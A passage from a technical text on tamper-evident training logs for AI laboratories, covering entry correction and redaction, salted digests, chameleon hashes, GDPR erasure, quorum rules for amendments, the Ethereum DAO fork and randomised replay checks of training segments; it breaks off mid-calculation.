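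The laboratory would otherwise decide when to ask for signatures, so the regulator has to set the schedule. A log head may be late only because a witness was offline, but the entries written during the delay are the ones to check first.

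## Correcting, redacting or replacing an entry

Once witnesses have signed a log head, the laboratory can't change the entries it covers without detection. This causes problems when the laboratory has an honest reason to change one. An engineer may have typed the wrong dataset version. An entry may contain a password pasted into a comment, or a name that the law requires the laboratory to erase. If a log accepts free text, someone can also put unlawful material in it. Ateniese, Magri and colleagues (2017), in *Redactable Blockchain*, report that Bitcoin's blockchain contains child pornography, and warn that people may stop storing copies of the blockchain for fear of prosecution. A hardware fault can corrupt the log itself.

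### Rolling back a model adds an entry

Returning to an earlier version of a model may seem like a reason to shorten the log, but it only makes the log longer. Suppose the laboratory releases checkpoint 100 in May, finds that it gives dangerous medical advice, and replaces it with checkpoint 90 in June. The log gets a new entry:

```
event_type:   ModelRolledBack
from:         checkpoint 100, digest 40be...9a17
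to:           checkpoint 90, digest c8d3...5f62
reason:       dangerous medical advice, incident 14
approved by:  head of testing, staff no. 045
```

The laboratory keeps the entries for segments 91 to 100 because customers used checkpoint 100 for a month and may need to find out what went into it. If the laboratory deleted those entries to make the log match the model, it could no longer produce a consistency proof from the log heads that witnesses signed in May.

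The laboratory could also shorten the log by accident. If the log sits on the same server as the model, restoring that server from an April backup also restores the April log. The next entries would conflict with log heads the laboratory has already signed, and outsiders would see a split view. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* lists a similar case from 2017, when a botched database recovery led to inconsistent log heads in a public log of website certificates. The log should therefore have its own backups, and the laboratory should compare any restored copy with the latest signed log head before adding to it.

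### Five forms of amendment

The table lists five ways to amend entry 63, from the mildest to the most severe.

| Form | Old text of entry 63 | January's log head | Can a newcomer see that something changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting entry | Stays | Still matches | Yes |
| Removal of the text, with the digest kept | Gone | Still matches | Yes |
| Safe deletion under a fixed rule | Gone, often with its neighbours | Still matches, but some proofs are lost | Yes |
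| Rewriting with a chameleon hash | Replaced | Still matches | No |
| New log | Only in the old log, if anyone keeps it | Belongs to the old log | Yes, if the new log names the old one |

### A correcting entry

For an ordinary mistake, the laboratory adds an entry that names the old one and gives its digest:

```
event_id:    run-07/correction-004
timestamp:   2026-02-02T10:20:00Z
event_type:  EntryCorrected
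corrects:    run-07/segment-063, digest 03fe...d81b
field:       dataset_id
old value:   novels-b, version 3
new value:   novels-b, version 4
reason:      version number copied from an old list
evidence:    storage server's delivery list, digest 52aa...e07b
```

A later reader can still check both versions and see when the correction was made. A dishonest laboratory gains little from this form of correction. It could "correct" novels-b to novels-a in June, but the old name would stay in the log, and a regulator would ask why the correction took five months.

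The weakness is that the old entry doesn't link to its correction. A customer who received entry 63 with an inclusion proof in January can check it in July, and the proof will still pass. To learn about the correction, the customer has to search the later entries or rely on someone who does.

### Removing the text and keeping the digest

A correction doesn't help if the old text itself is the problem. The laboratory can then delete the text of entry 63 and keep its digest. In the tree, a reader needs only that digest, L63, to check all the other entries against the log head. A simple hash chain needs some preparation, because each link covers the full text of its entry. If the laboratory hashes the text first and chains the result, it can later delete the text without breaking the chain:

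```
C[i] = H( C[i-1] ‖ H( X[i] ) )
```

Deleting the whole entry to hide one staff number would be excessive. If the laboratory gives each field its own digest from the start and builds the entry's digest from those, it can remove one field and leave the others readable. A new entry should state which field the laboratory removed, the legal ground for removing it, and who approved the removal.

A reader can then check that the entry existed, when it was added to the log, and whether any copy that turns up is genuine. But the reader has to trust the laboratory's account of what the missing text was about. A laboratory that wants to hide novels-b could remove the dataset's name as a "trade secret", and the log would show only that a name is missing. An outside auditor should therefore read the text before the laboratory deletes it.

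### Guessing what was removed

A digest can reveal a short text, as it could have revealed the laboratory's random seed. If the laboratory blacks out the three-digit staff number in entry 63 but publishes the rest with the entry's old digest, anyone can find the engineer's number by trying all 1,000 possibilities. Hashing the staff number separately makes this even easier, because the reader no longer needs the rest of the entry.

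The remedy is also the same. The laboratory adds a long random value, here called a salt, before hashing:

```
digest in the log = H( salt ‖ text )
```

The laboratory keeps the salt, say 32 random bytes, outside the log and shows it to auditors with the text. When the engineer asks for erasure, the laboratory destroys both the salt and the text, and the digest that remains cannot be used to identify the engineer.

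The laboratory has to add the salt when it first writes the entry, since adding one later would change the digest. Each field needs a different salt, or an auditor who receives the salt for one field could test guesses about the others. The laboratory also has to destroy every copy of the salt, including those in backups. Entry 63 is signed with the engineer's own key, so anyone with a list of the staff's public keys can identify the engineer by checking the signature against each one. The laboratory would have to remove that signature as well, or have the recorder sign entries from the start.

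Once a salt is destroyed, nobody can show that a copy of the original entry is genuine unless the salt was kept with that copy. That is acceptable for a staff number, but it would help a laboratory that wants to deny having used novels-b. The regulator could hold a copy of the salt for the dataset's name, so that the laboratory can't destroy the evidence on its own.

### Safe deletion under a fixed rule

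Sometimes a keeper wants to remove thousands of entries, such as old messages that say only that no training job was running. An outsider then needs to know that no important entry disappeared with them. Crosby and Wallach solve this with a method they call safe deletion. Each entry gets a mark, "keep" or "may go", and the marks become part of the tree. In slightly simplified form:

```
mark of a pair   = "keep" if either half is marked "keep"
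digest of a pair = H( 0x01 ‖ left digest and mark ‖ right digest and mark )
```

Suppose a log has eight entries, E1 to E8. E3 records a waiver, and the other seven are idle messages.

```
                    E1-8
                    keep
                /          \
            E1-4            E5-8
            keep            may go
           /     \
       E1-2       E3-4
       may go     keep
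                 /    \
               E3      E4
              keep    may go
```

The keeper can delete the seven idle messages and keep E3, plus a stub, made up of a digest and a mark, for each of E4, E1-2 and E5-8. An auditor recomputes the top digest from E3 and the stubs and checks that no stub is marked "keep". If the keeper had also deleted the waiver, its stub would be marked "keep" and the check would fail. Changing that mark would change the top digest, which outsiders already have.

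The mark could be the date until which the laboratory must keep an entry, rather than a yes or no. Each pair then takes the later of its two dates. If the log also marks every correcting entry, a customer can ask for all of them and for a proof that the list is complete.

Crosby and Wallach tested safe deletion on their log of four million system messages by removing everything except the messages from one server. This left 1.92% of the messages. The resulting file, including the stubs, was 2.29% of the original's size and took 14 seconds to produce.

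The method has several limits. The keeper has to choose the marking rule when creating the log and can't change the rule later. Someone also has to check the marks while the entries still exist, because a dishonest laboratory could mark entry 63 "may go" on the day it writes the entry. Deletion also makes some proofs impossible. After E5 to E8 are gone, the keeper can't produce a consistency proof for a regulator whose only log head dates from when the log had six entries. The regulator has to compare that head with a later one before the deletion. Safe deletion also saves no space on write-once storage.

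### Rewriting with a chameleon hash

Ateniese and colleagues go further and let an authorised party replace the text without changing the digest. They use a chameleon hash, which computes the digest from the text and a random number. Anyone can compute the digest, but only the holder of a secret key can find a second random number that gives a different text the same digest.

Here is a toy version, where m stands for the text, r is the random number, and "mod 23" means the remainder after dividing by 23:

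```
digest = 2^m × 8^r  mod 23

original text:  m = 5, r = 1    digest = 3
new text:       m = 7, r = 4    digest = 3
```

The secret key is 3, because 8 is 2 to the power of 3. The digest is therefore 2 to the power of m + 3r. When powers of 2 are divided by 23, the remainders repeat every 11 steps, so the keyholder needs an r that keeps m + 3r the same or changes it by a multiple of 11. The original text gives 5 + 3 = 8, and the new one gives 7 + 12 = 19, which is 11 more. Anyone can work out the key with numbers this small, but nobody knows a practical way to do it when they are hundreds of digits long.

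With this simple version, publishing a single rewrite would let anyone make rewrites. Someone who sees both pairs of numbers knows that 5 + k and 7 + 4k differ by a multiple of 11, and can solve for the key, k = 3. Ateniese and colleagues designed a version in which the keyholder can safely publish any number of rewrites.

The bigger problem is that changing an entry leaves everything outside it the same, even though the record is supposed to reveal changes. If the laboratory has both the secret key and the engineer's signing key, it can replace novels-b with novels-a in June, and January's log head and all its witness signatures will still match, so only someone who kept the old text can detect the change. Ateniese and colleagues acknowledge that newcomers to their blockchain can't see that its history has changed.

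The log can still be tamper-evident if it records each rewrite in a way that the keyholder can't undo. Ateniese and colleagues worked with the consulting firm Accenture on a prototype that leaves a permanent "scar" on a changed block. Designers can choose to omit the scar, and the resulting patent, Ateniese, Chiaramonte and colleagues' *Rewritable blockchain* (2018), covers rewriting in "non-tamper-evident or tamper-evident" form. *Redactable Blockchain Solutions for IoT* (2024) reviews later designs that trace a rewrite to the person responsible or impose a financial penalty for abuse. The key can also be split among several parties so that none can rewrite alone, but someone must then decide who those parties should be. If they lose the key, the chain becomes an ordinary one that nobody can rewrite.

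A laboratory could keep only a digest in the record and store the text elsewhere. Ateniese and colleagues object that the text then needs separate protection, and that anyone with the original can still use the digest to prove it was there. The second objection is weaker if the digest is salted and the laboratory can destroy the salt. They also want blockchain programs to have updatable storage, which a training record doesn't need. A salted digest gives the laboratory most of the privacy of rewriting the entry, and readers can see that text is missing. Neither method changes copies that other people made earlier.

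### One wrong bit in Yeti 2022

The company DigiCert ran Yeti 2022, a public log of website certificates. The log failed because of a single wrong bit, and nobody could repair it.

Ayer (2021), in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, describes how his monitoring service raised an alert about a DigiCert log on 30 June 2021. The service had downloaded the log's first 65,569,149 entries and computed a top digest that didn't match the one DigiCert had signed. Ayer traced the problem to entry 65,562,066. He writes that DigiCert reported the next day that this entry had "shifted one bit" before the company signed the top digest. Ayer then computed the entry's correct digest and flipped its 256 bits one at a time. Flipping the last bit of the first byte gave a digest that was in the log's tree.

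In hexadecimal, the correct digest began with b72e and the one in the tree began with b62e, a difference of one bit. Andrew Ayer suggested on the mailing list for certificate logs that the most likely cause was a cosmic ray or similar hardware error. The evidence for an accident is strong, because swapping the certificate would have changed about half of the digest's 256 bits.

DigiCert had two conceivable ways to repair the log. It could have looked for a certificate whose digest began with b62e and matched all the other bits, but that would have meant breaking the hash function. It could also have corrected the tree and signed a new log head for the same number of entries, but then it would have signed two different histories, which monitors look for. An earlier log, Nimbus 2018, had been easier to fix because its signed tree was right and only the entries it sent to readers were wrong.

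O'Brien (2021), writing for Google's browser team in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, confirmed the wrong bit and its position, and stressed that there was no evidence that DigiCert was at fault. Chrome retired the log on 21 July. Websites kept working because Chrome requires receipts from more than one log and still partly counted Yeti 2022's old receipts. This is a good reason for the laboratory to register its entries with several logs too. It could also recompute each new digest from the stored entry before signing a log head, which would catch most errors of this kind while they can still be fixed.

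Ayer counts 23 failures of certificate logs between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal, and attributes only two to cosmic rays. Twelve came from logs that accepted entries faster than they could add them to the tree, or from unsuitable storage such as ordinary databases. *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome* (DeBlasio, 2022) reports that two other Yeti logs had to close after database failures that DigiCert couldn't repair. Ayer recommends that a log issue a receipt only after signing and storing the new log head.

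### Starting a new log

When a log is beyond repair, its keeper can freeze it and start another. Operators of certificate logs also do this for routine reasons. Let's Encrypt, for example, made its Oak log read-only and offered two new ones, Sycamore and Willow. Certificates expire, so an old certificate log matters less each year. A model's history can matter for decades, so the laboratory has to connect the new log to the old one. The first entry could look like this:

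```
event_type:       LogStarted
continues:        lab.example/model-a
old log's key:    digest 7f1d...03bc
continues after:  entry 62, top digest 2c95...ae40
old log's end:    entry 100, top digest 91f3...c05e
reason:           entry 63 doesn't match its digest
old log kept at:  the regulator and two universities
```

If the old log survives, a reader can check the first 62 entries against the old log heads and see what the laboratory left out or wrote again. No consistency proof connects the old log's later heads to the new log, so the reader must compare the remaining entries one by one. If the old log is gone, the reader has only the laboratory's account and any log heads that witnesses or customers kept.

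The laboratory could pretend that a hardware error damaged entry 63, just as it could falsely claim that a key was stolen, then restart the log after entry 62 and write a more convenient version. If it blames a single wrong bit, an auditor can repeat Ayer's test on the surviving entry. If it claims to have lost the whole database, the auditor may have nothing to test and will need copies from outside. The laboratory should therefore give outsiders copies of the log while the log still works.

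### The right to erasure

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with exceptions such as data needed for legal claims. This right conflicts with logs that allow entries to be added but not removed. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, published draft guidelines on blockchains in April 2025 and adopted the final version on 7 July 2026.

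The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) reject technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the GDPR. They advise against putting personal data on a blockchain, whether in plain text, encrypted or hashed. If an organisation has to put something there, the EDPB prefers a pointer, a commitment or a digest made with a secret key, with the data stored elsewhere.

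The EDPB treats even a salted digest as personal data. But it accepts that once the salt is deleted, nobody should be able to link the digest to the original, provided the hash function stays secure and the salt never leaked. The digest can then stay in the chain so that people can check the other entries. Encrypting the data and later deleting the key works similarly, but the EDPB warns that even good encryption will be "overtaken by time" if the chain lasts indefinitely.

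A later entry that cancels the earlier one may be enough to correct a mistake, even though the earlier entry stays visible. It isn't enough if the person the data describes is entitled to have the wrong data erased. The most controversial passage says that when the designers haven't planned for deletion, complying with an erasure request "may require deleting the whole blockchain".

Aksoy, Aksoy and Cantisani objected to this during the consultation, arguing that the draft overlooked the immutability of blockchains and did not reflect how they operate. Other respondents disputed that a public key or wallet address counts as personal data, or claimed that the guidelines would "ban Bitcoin". In its report on the consultation, the EDPB (2026) replied that most of the criticism came from misunderstandings of the GDPR or concerned matters outside its powers. It clarified some terms but kept its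 position on erasure. The law firm Slaughter and May also found very few changes from the draft.

The objection has some force for a public blockchain, where thousands of strangers hold copies and nobody can order them all to delete an entry. It is much weaker for the laboratory, which runs its own log and can separate names from digests before it makes the first entry. Parts of the guidelines don't apply to a chain that one organisation runs for itself, although the GDPR still covers the personal data in it. The laboratory should be more careful if it anchors the log on a public blockchain, because it can't delete anything it publishes there.

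It is less certain when a leftover digest stops being personal data. The EDPB has drafted guidelines on anonymisation, which the law firm Gornitzky (2026) expects to clarify this. Until the guidelines are final, a laboratory that destroys a salt should record when it did so and who confirmed it, without repeating the erased data.

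## Deciding who must agree to a change

Readers can trust a redaction only as much as they trust the people who approved it. If the laboratory approves its own amendments, it can black out the name novels-b and be the only one to sign the explanation. Requiring other parties' consent addresses this, but any consent rule gives somebody the power to block honest changes or push through dishonest ones.

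### Four rules compared

The table compares four common rules. The two in the middle use a group of seven members.

| Rule | Who can block a change | Who can force a change | If members vanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | The owner | The owner | Changes stop when the owner or the key is gone |
| Five signatures out of seven | Any three members | Any five members | Changes continue with two missing and stop with three missing |
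| An agreement protocol with seven members | Any three members | Any five members | The same, and the others can replace a missing leader |
| An open blockchain | Whoever has most of the computing power or a large share of the stake | Whoever has most of the computing power or stake | The rest usually carry on, but a majority becomes cheaper to acquire |

Having one owner is fast and avoids disputes about the order of changes. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a logging system for AI agents on personal computers in which a single program writes every entry, handling about 400 actions per second. Zhang acknowledges that a user with full control of the computer can still rewrite the log. Having one owner therefore suits people who want to monitor their own AI agents, but not a laboratory that its regulator distrusts.

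Requiring five signatures out of seven takes little more than seven keys and an email list, but the rule can fail when people propose two changes at once. Suppose members A, B and C sign one correction to entry 63, D and E sign a different one, and F and G don't answer, so neither correction has five signatures. A, B and C could switch to the second correction, but F and G may have secretly signed the first. Both would then have five signatures, and the log would contain two conflicting corrections to the same entry.

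An agreement protocol prevents this by adding a round of messages. *Attested Append-Only Memory* (Chun, Maniatis and colleagues, 2007) describes a well-known protocol called PBFT. One member leads and proposes an amendment, and the others announce that they have received it. A member commits to the amendment only after seeing that five members, including the leader, back the same one. The amendment takes effect when five have committed. If the leader goes silent, the members choose the next leader and report which amendments already had five backers. The new leader has to propose those again, so an amendment that may have taken effect can't get lost.

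An outsider who wants to know the result needs matching answers from three members. If at most two members are dishonest, at least one of the three answers is honest.

### Why two dishonest members require a group of seven

A quorum of witnesses had to be large enough that any two quorums would share an honest member. The same condition stops a group from approving two conflicting amendments. But the group must also be able to reach the quorum when some members don't answer.

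Silence is hard to interpret. A member who doesn't answer may be dishonest, or may be honest with a broken internet connection. Chun and colleagues assume that messages arrive eventually but that nobody knows how long they might take. The group therefore can't wait for everyone, and has to be able to decide with f members silent. As before, n is the number of members, q is the quorum and f is the number of dishonest members:

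```
no conflicting amendments:         2q − n ≥ f + 1
reachable with f members silent:   q ≤ n − f

largest allowed quorum, q = n − f:
                                   2(n − f) − n ≥ f + 1
                                   n ≥ 3f + 1
```

With two dishonest members, this gives seven members and a quorum of five, as it did for the witnesses. If two honest members are offline, the five who answer may include both dishonest members, but the three honest ones still outnumber them. In a group of six, only four would answer, and two of those could be dishonest, leaving a tie.

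If a third member of the seven becomes dishonest, both guarantees fail. The three can block every amendment by refusing to sign. They can also pass two conflicting amendments by signing one with A and B and the other with C and D, as long as each pair sees only one version and finds it reasonable. Passing an amendment that no honest member accepts would still require five dishonest members.

A group that looks after a model's history for decades should expect that, at some point, more of its members will fail than it can tolerate. In *Tiered Fault Tolerance for Long-Term Integrity* (2009), Chun, Maniatis and colleagues argue that this is inevitable for long-term services. A group can postpone it by replacing members as soon as they disappear or become unreliable, so it needs a rule for replacements from the start.

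### A small log that its owner can't edit

Much of the difficulty in reaching agreement comes from members who send conflicting messages to others. To prevent this, Chun and colleagues give each member a small trusted log, called attested append-only memory. A member must add each message to this log before sending it. The log assigns the message the next free number, links it to earlier messages in a hash chain, and returns a signed statement of its position. Other members ignore any message without such a statement. The log has no command for replacing an entry, so a member can't show A one vote at position 12 and show B a different one.

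A dishonest member can still lie or stay silent, but now has to tell everyone the same lie. Two quorums therefore need to share only one member, who doesn't have to be honest:

```
no conflicting amendments:         2q − n ≥ 1
reachable with f members silent:   q ≤ n − f
together:                          n ≥ 2f + 1
```

A group now needs five members instead of seven to tolerate two dishonest ones, with a quorum of three. A group of seven can tolerate three dishonest members, with a quorum of four. In tests on a shared file system, the version with this protection was about 4% slower than ordinary PBFT and about 24% slower than a single server without any protection.

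Chun and colleagues also describe a simpler version that uses the trusted logs only for answers to outsiders. With seven members, it keeps working if up to two are dishonest. If three or four are dishonest, it may stop, but it won't give outsiders conflicting results. For a model's history, a stoppage is usually better than two contradictory records.

The smaller group offers less protection against bad amendments. If two members are dishonest, an amendment needs at least three honest signatures under a quorum of five out of seven, but only one under a quorum of three out of five. The trusted log prevents contradictions, but it doesn't prevent one careless member from supplying that signature. A laboratory's regulator might therefore want both the trusted logs and the larger quorum.

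People also have to trust whoever makes or runs the trusted log. Chun and colleagues consider five ways to build one, including separate software on the same computer and a dedicated chip. Only two, a service run by a trusted outsider and tamper-resistant hardware, protect against a dishonest owner. The others protect an honest owner from intruders. Chun and colleagues tested a software version, so their speed measurements don't show how well a chip resists its owner.

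If all the members buy the same chip, one flaw in it could let every dishonest member tell different lies to different people. Members also have to register their log's key in advance and use only that key, because someone with two logs could put a different vote in each.

### Voting with computing power

The laboratory can choose seven members, but a public blockchain such as Bitcoin has no membership list. If each key had one vote, anyone could create a thousand keys and vote a thousand times. Bitcoin therefore gives influence in proportion to computing power. Participants called miners compete to solve a puzzle, and the winner adds the next block of entries. Other blockchains use stake, the amount of the currency a participant holds.

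Deuber, Magri and Thyagarajan (2019), in *Redactable Blockchain in the Permissionless Setting*, propose a way for miners to vote on removing data from such a chain. For Bitcoin, it works like this:

1. Someone publishes a request with the digests of the old entry and its replacement, and pays a fee to discourage spam.
2. Miners check that the replacement only removes data, that the removed data doesn't affect any payment, and that it isn't a vote on another removal.
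3. For the next 1,024 blocks after the request is securely in the chain, each miner who agrees puts the request's digest in any block they produce.
4. If more than half of those blocks contain the digest, everyone replaces the old entry.

Each block has an extra field that stores the top digest of its original contents. After a removal, the block no longer matches its new contents, but a reader can check the old digest and then look for the votes. The change therefore stays visible, unlike a rewrite with a chameleon hash. A chain is also invalid if it omits an approved removal, which stops miners from ignoring the result of a vote.

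Deuber and colleagues tested a Python prototype on chains of 50,000 blocks, about as many as Bitcoin adds in a year. Checking a chain with 5,000 removals took less than 3% longer than checking one without any.

An attacker provably can't get a removal approved without honest votes if the required share of votes is larger than the attacker's share of the blocks. Any difference between two honest users' settled histories must then come from an approved removal. The proof assumes that the hash function is secure and the underlying blockchain works properly.

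An attacker might not need many honest votes, though: one with 40% of the blocks needs votes in about one in six of the others for a majority. An attacker with 49% of the computing power would get more than half of the 1,024 blocks by luck about a quarter of the time, and could make another request after each failure. With 45%, the chance is below one in a thousand. The threshold therefore protects well against an attacker with a third of the computing power but poorly against one with nearly half.

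The vote is also slow. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, so a vote lasting 1,024 blocks takes about a week. *Towards Data Redaction in Bitcoin* (2023) objects that a participant who wants to delete unlawful data from their own computer has to start a vote and wait for days. It proposes a method that lets each participant delete data individually within minutes. *Redactable Blockchain Solutions for IoT* adds that delays get worse when several people request changes at once.

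### The 2016 Ethereum fork

Ethereum is a public blockchain that can run programs as well as record payments. In 2016 its users had to decide whether to reverse the effects of a theft from The DAO, an investment fund run by one of these programs. A bug let a user withdraw money repeatedly before the program updated the balance. The thief took ether, Ethereum's currency, worth roughly $60 million, according to Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026).

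The thief couldn't spend the money at once because the program imposed a waiting period. Developers used this time to prepare a hard fork, a change to the rules that all users must install to stay on the same chain. The Ethereum Foundation's *To fork or not to fork* (2016) stated on 15 July that neither the foundation nor any other single body could make the decision. The foundation used Carbonvote, an informal poll that gave holders one vote per ether. The result would set the default in Geth, a program many users ran to take part in Ethereum.

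About 85% of the votes supported the fork, according to The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack*. But turnout was only 4.5%, as Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin reports in *Notes on Blockchain Governance* (2017). Together, these figures suggest that holders of less than 4% of all ether voted for the change.

Kathleen Breitman's *Why Ethereum's Hard Fork Will Cause Problems in the Coming Year*, in Bitcoin Magazine, objects that voting closed in less than 24 hours and that the foundation publicised the vote only on its blog, Twitter and Reddit. It also points out that former Ethereum developers had founded The DAO, and that several people at the foundation owned shares in it. Breitman was building Tezos, a rival blockchain with formal voting, so she had her own reason to find fault with informal polls, but her complaints about the short notice and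 the conflicts of interest are still reasonable.

The fork took effect on 20 July at block 1,920,000. According to Buterin's *Hard Fork Completed* (2016), roughly 85% of miners followed the fork, which moved about 12 million ether into a contract from which investors could withdraw their money. The amount was more than the thief had taken because it included money that friendly hackers had moved to safety.

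The fork left the old blocks unchanged, so anyone can still see the theft in them, though people often describe the fork as rewriting history. The developers added an exception to the rules, which moved the money at one specific block. In the laboratory's terms, this was closer to a correcting entry than to a replacement.

A minority refused to install the change and continued the old chain as Ethereum Classic. Its *Declaration of Independence* promised a blockchain "truly free from censorship, fraud or third party interference". The majority couldn't force this minority to stop using the old chain. Readers of a forked record therefore have to know which version they are looking at. The laboratory's log could likewise split into one version that the regulator accepts and another that some customers keep using.

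The users who followed the fork weren't entirely free to choose either. Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer, argues in *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote* that developers can strongly influence which software people run, because a currency is worth little unless its users agree on the rules. Few users would want to stay on a chain that everyone else had left. Todd demanded a vote because of this influence, but the foundation still chose the poll, its timing and what the result would control.

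### Majority attacks on Ethereum Classic

Ethereum Classic kept the old history but only a small part of the computing power. Breitman had warned that a fork makes the smaller network easier to take over.

In a majority attack, an attacker sends coins to an exchange, trades them for another currency and withdraws it. Meanwhile, they secretly build a second version of the recent blocks that leaves out the original payment. With more than half the network's computing power, they can make this version longer than the public one. When they publish it, everyone's software switches to it, because the software accepts the chain with the most work behind it. The attacker then has both the original coins and the currency they withdrew.

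In January 2019 the exchange Coinbase reported that attackers had spent about 219,500 Ethereum Classic coins, then worth about $1.1 million, twice. Three more attacks followed in August 2020, and the last replaced more than 7,000 blocks. The attackers did not need anyone's approval, including by the kind of vote that Deuber and colleagues propose.

The same attack could remove a log's digest from a blockchain. If the laboratory anchors its log on a small chain in the evening, an attacker might replace the block containing the digest by the next day. The laboratory could then anchor a different version of the log. An anchor from several years ago is much safer, because the attacker would have to redo all the work since then. A regulator should therefore require laboratories to use a large blockchain, and should accept an anchor only after many more blocks have followed it.

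### Changing the rules for changes

Somebody also has to decide who may change the rules. The SCITT standard for outside log services, by Birkholz and colleagues, partly addresses this by requiring each service to publish its list of trusted signers and its policy on which statements it accepts, and to register both in its own log. The service must apply the latest registered policy to each new statement and give auditors enough information to repeat each check under the policy that applied at the time.

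But the standard lets the service's operator update the policy "at any time", without notice or anyone else's consent. Suppose the policy accepts approvals only from the laboratory's head of testing. On Monday the operator changes it to accept approvals from any employee. On Tuesday an engineer approves a model that failed its tests, and on Wednesday the operator restores the old policy. An auditor who repeats Tuesday's check finds the approval valid under Tuesday's policy.

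Both policy changes appear in the log, so an auditor who reads the policies in order will notice the two-day gap, but a customer who checks only the receipt won't. The standard lets customers apply their own checks, so the customer could decide in advance to reject any policy change that lacks five outside signatures or takes effect in less than 30 days.

The first policy can't be checked against an earlier one, so the standard offers three ways to set it. The operator can build it into the software, let the service accept the first policy it receives without checking it, or set it through a separate management system. The regulator should record the first policy's digest before the laboratory registers anything.

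### A rule table for the laboratory

The following table illustrates how the laboratory in the example might combine these rules. It does not describe an existing standard. The seven members are the regulator, two universities, a customers' association, an authors' society, an insurer and a standards institute. The laboratory can propose changes but cannot vote on them.

| Change | Who must agree | Waiting time |
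|---|---|---|
| Correcting a typing error that doesn't concern data, code, checkpoints or approvals | Two of the laboratory's staff | None |
| Removing a person's name after a legal request | The laboratory and one member who has read the text | None |
| Correcting an entry about data, code, checkpoints or approvals | Five of seven | 14 days |
| Removing text from such an entry | Five of seven, after the regulator has stored a sealed copy | 14 days |
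| Starting a new log after a failure | Five of seven | None |
| Replacing a member who has signed nothing for 90 days | Five of seven | 30 days |
| Replacing any other member | Six of seven | 30 days |
| Changing this table | Six of seven | 30 days |

Correcting novels-b from version 3 to version 4 would need five votes, even though it only fixes a typing error, because a dishonest laboratory would want to falsify a dataset's name or version. Approval by two of the laboratory's own employees would be a weak safeguard against that.

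The waiting time lets members and customers object before a change is made. It would be too long for unlawful material or a leaked password, so the laboratory may hide such text at once but may destroy it only after the vote.

A quorum of six does not meet the earlier condition, because two silent members can block the change. This is acceptable for changes to the table, since a blocked vote leaves the old rules in place. It would be worse for starting a new log, where a blocked vote could stop the laboratory from recording anything.

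The rule for replacing members has to be as strict as the rule for changing the table. If five members could replace anyone, they could replace one of the two who object to a new table, and the newcomer could give them the sixth vote. The exception for silent members carries less risk, because a member can stay in the group by signing one message every three months. Without it, once three members had vanished, the remaining four couldn't change anything that needs a vote, or even replace the missing members, and only a court or a new contract could help them.

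The laboratory should register the table before training starts and log every vote, including rejections. A new version of the table should apply only to proposals made after it takes effect. Otherwise the members could lower a threshold after a failed vote and declare the proposal passed.

No row allows anyone to change a log head that witnesses have signed, and the witnesses would reject a rewritten log whatever the seven members decide.

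### Voters who are chosen, bought or pressured

The main objection to all these rules is that voters may not be independent. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) argues that blockchains make votes unusually easy to buy. In an ordinary election, vote buying is usually a crime, a secret ballot stops the buyer from checking the vote, and the seller can't be sure of getting paid. On a blockchain, a program can check the vote and pay the bribe automatically, and the buyer may be anonymous.

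Hacking Distributed presents a working example of vote buying for Carbonvote, the poll used before the Ethereum fork. Holders deposit their ether in a program that votes "yes" with all of it, then returns it with a bribe after the vote. A more elaborate version uses trusted hardware to hide how many people have sold their votes. Trusted hardware, which can stop members from contradicting themselves, can therefore also help a buyer control them.

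Bribes can be small because each voter has little influence on the result. Buterin's essay cites Lisk, a blockchain whose coin holders elect 101 delegates. Two groups that openly paid voters had 55 and 33 of the delegates as members. Buterin considers an advisory vote safer than one that takes effect automatically, because the community can ignore a result it considers corrupt. Carbonvote, for instance, excluded the known addresses of exchanges, which could otherwise have voted with their customers' coins.

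A group of seven named institutions has different weaknesses. Someone buying votes has to persuade only five members to pass a change, or three to block one. But each member has a reputation to lose and a contract that the regulator can enforce. Members also sign their votes, which gives a buyer proof that they voted as promised. Elections use secret ballots to prevent this. For seven institutions, public votes still seem better, because customers need to know who approved the removal of a dataset's name.

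Choosing the members may matter more than preventing bribes, because a laboratory that picks and pays all seven won't need to bribe them. With a quorum of five and a limit of two dishonest members, no single organisation should appoint or fund more than two. The members should also be spread across countries so that no one government can order five of them to sign. None of this helps if the members are all friends, or if they all depend on the laboratory's models for their work.

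The other part of the objection is that a vote settles which record people accept but not whether it is true. This matters less for a currency, because its ownership depends largely on what its users accept. After the Ethereum fork, people disagreed about who should own the ether, but nobody disputed that the withdrawals had happened. A vote can't change which dataset the machines read on 14 January, so all seven members could vote that segment 63 used novels-a and still be wrong.

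Honest members can also approve a false correction if the evidence is false. The laboratory might show them a forged delivery list from its storage server, and five careful people might believe it. Each member should therefore sign a short statement of what they checked, with the digests of the documents they saw. If somebody later proves the list was forged, readers can find every amendment that relied on it.

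## Replaying part of a run to check its record

The forged delivery list would fool the seven members because they see only documents. A log has the same weakness if the laboratory trains on novels-b but writes novels-a when it first makes entry 63. A checker can detect the false entry by loading checkpoint 62, training on novels-a for 100 steps with the recorded settings, and comparing the result with checkpoint 63.

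### Committing first and choosing afterwards

The laboratory must commit to every checkpoint before the checker chooses which segments to replay. If it knew the choice in advance, it could train those segments as declared and train the others however it liked. The laboratory is committed once witnesses sign a log head that covers all 100 segment entries. The checker then picks, say, ten segments at random. For each one, the laboratory hands over the data and the checkpoints at either end. The checker compares their digests with the log, reruns the steps, and compares the result with the recorded end checkpoint.

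The trainer and the checker must also be unable to influence which segments are replayed. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) selects the segments by hashing the trainer's commitments together with a random value that becomes public only after the commitments are made, such as the digest of a new block on a blockchain. Anyone can repeat the calculation to confirm that the checker didn't pick easy segments to help the trainer.

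Each recorded segment starts from the checkpoint that ended the previous one, so the laboratory can't pick a convenient starting point for each segment. If it invents checkpoint 63, a replay of segment 64 may fail as well, unless the laboratory really continued training from the invented file.

### The chance of finding a false segment

If one of the 100 segments is false and the checker replays ten, the chance of picking the false one is 10%. If ten are false, the chance of missing all of them is

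```
90/100 × 89/99 × 88/98 × ... × 81/91  =  0.33
```

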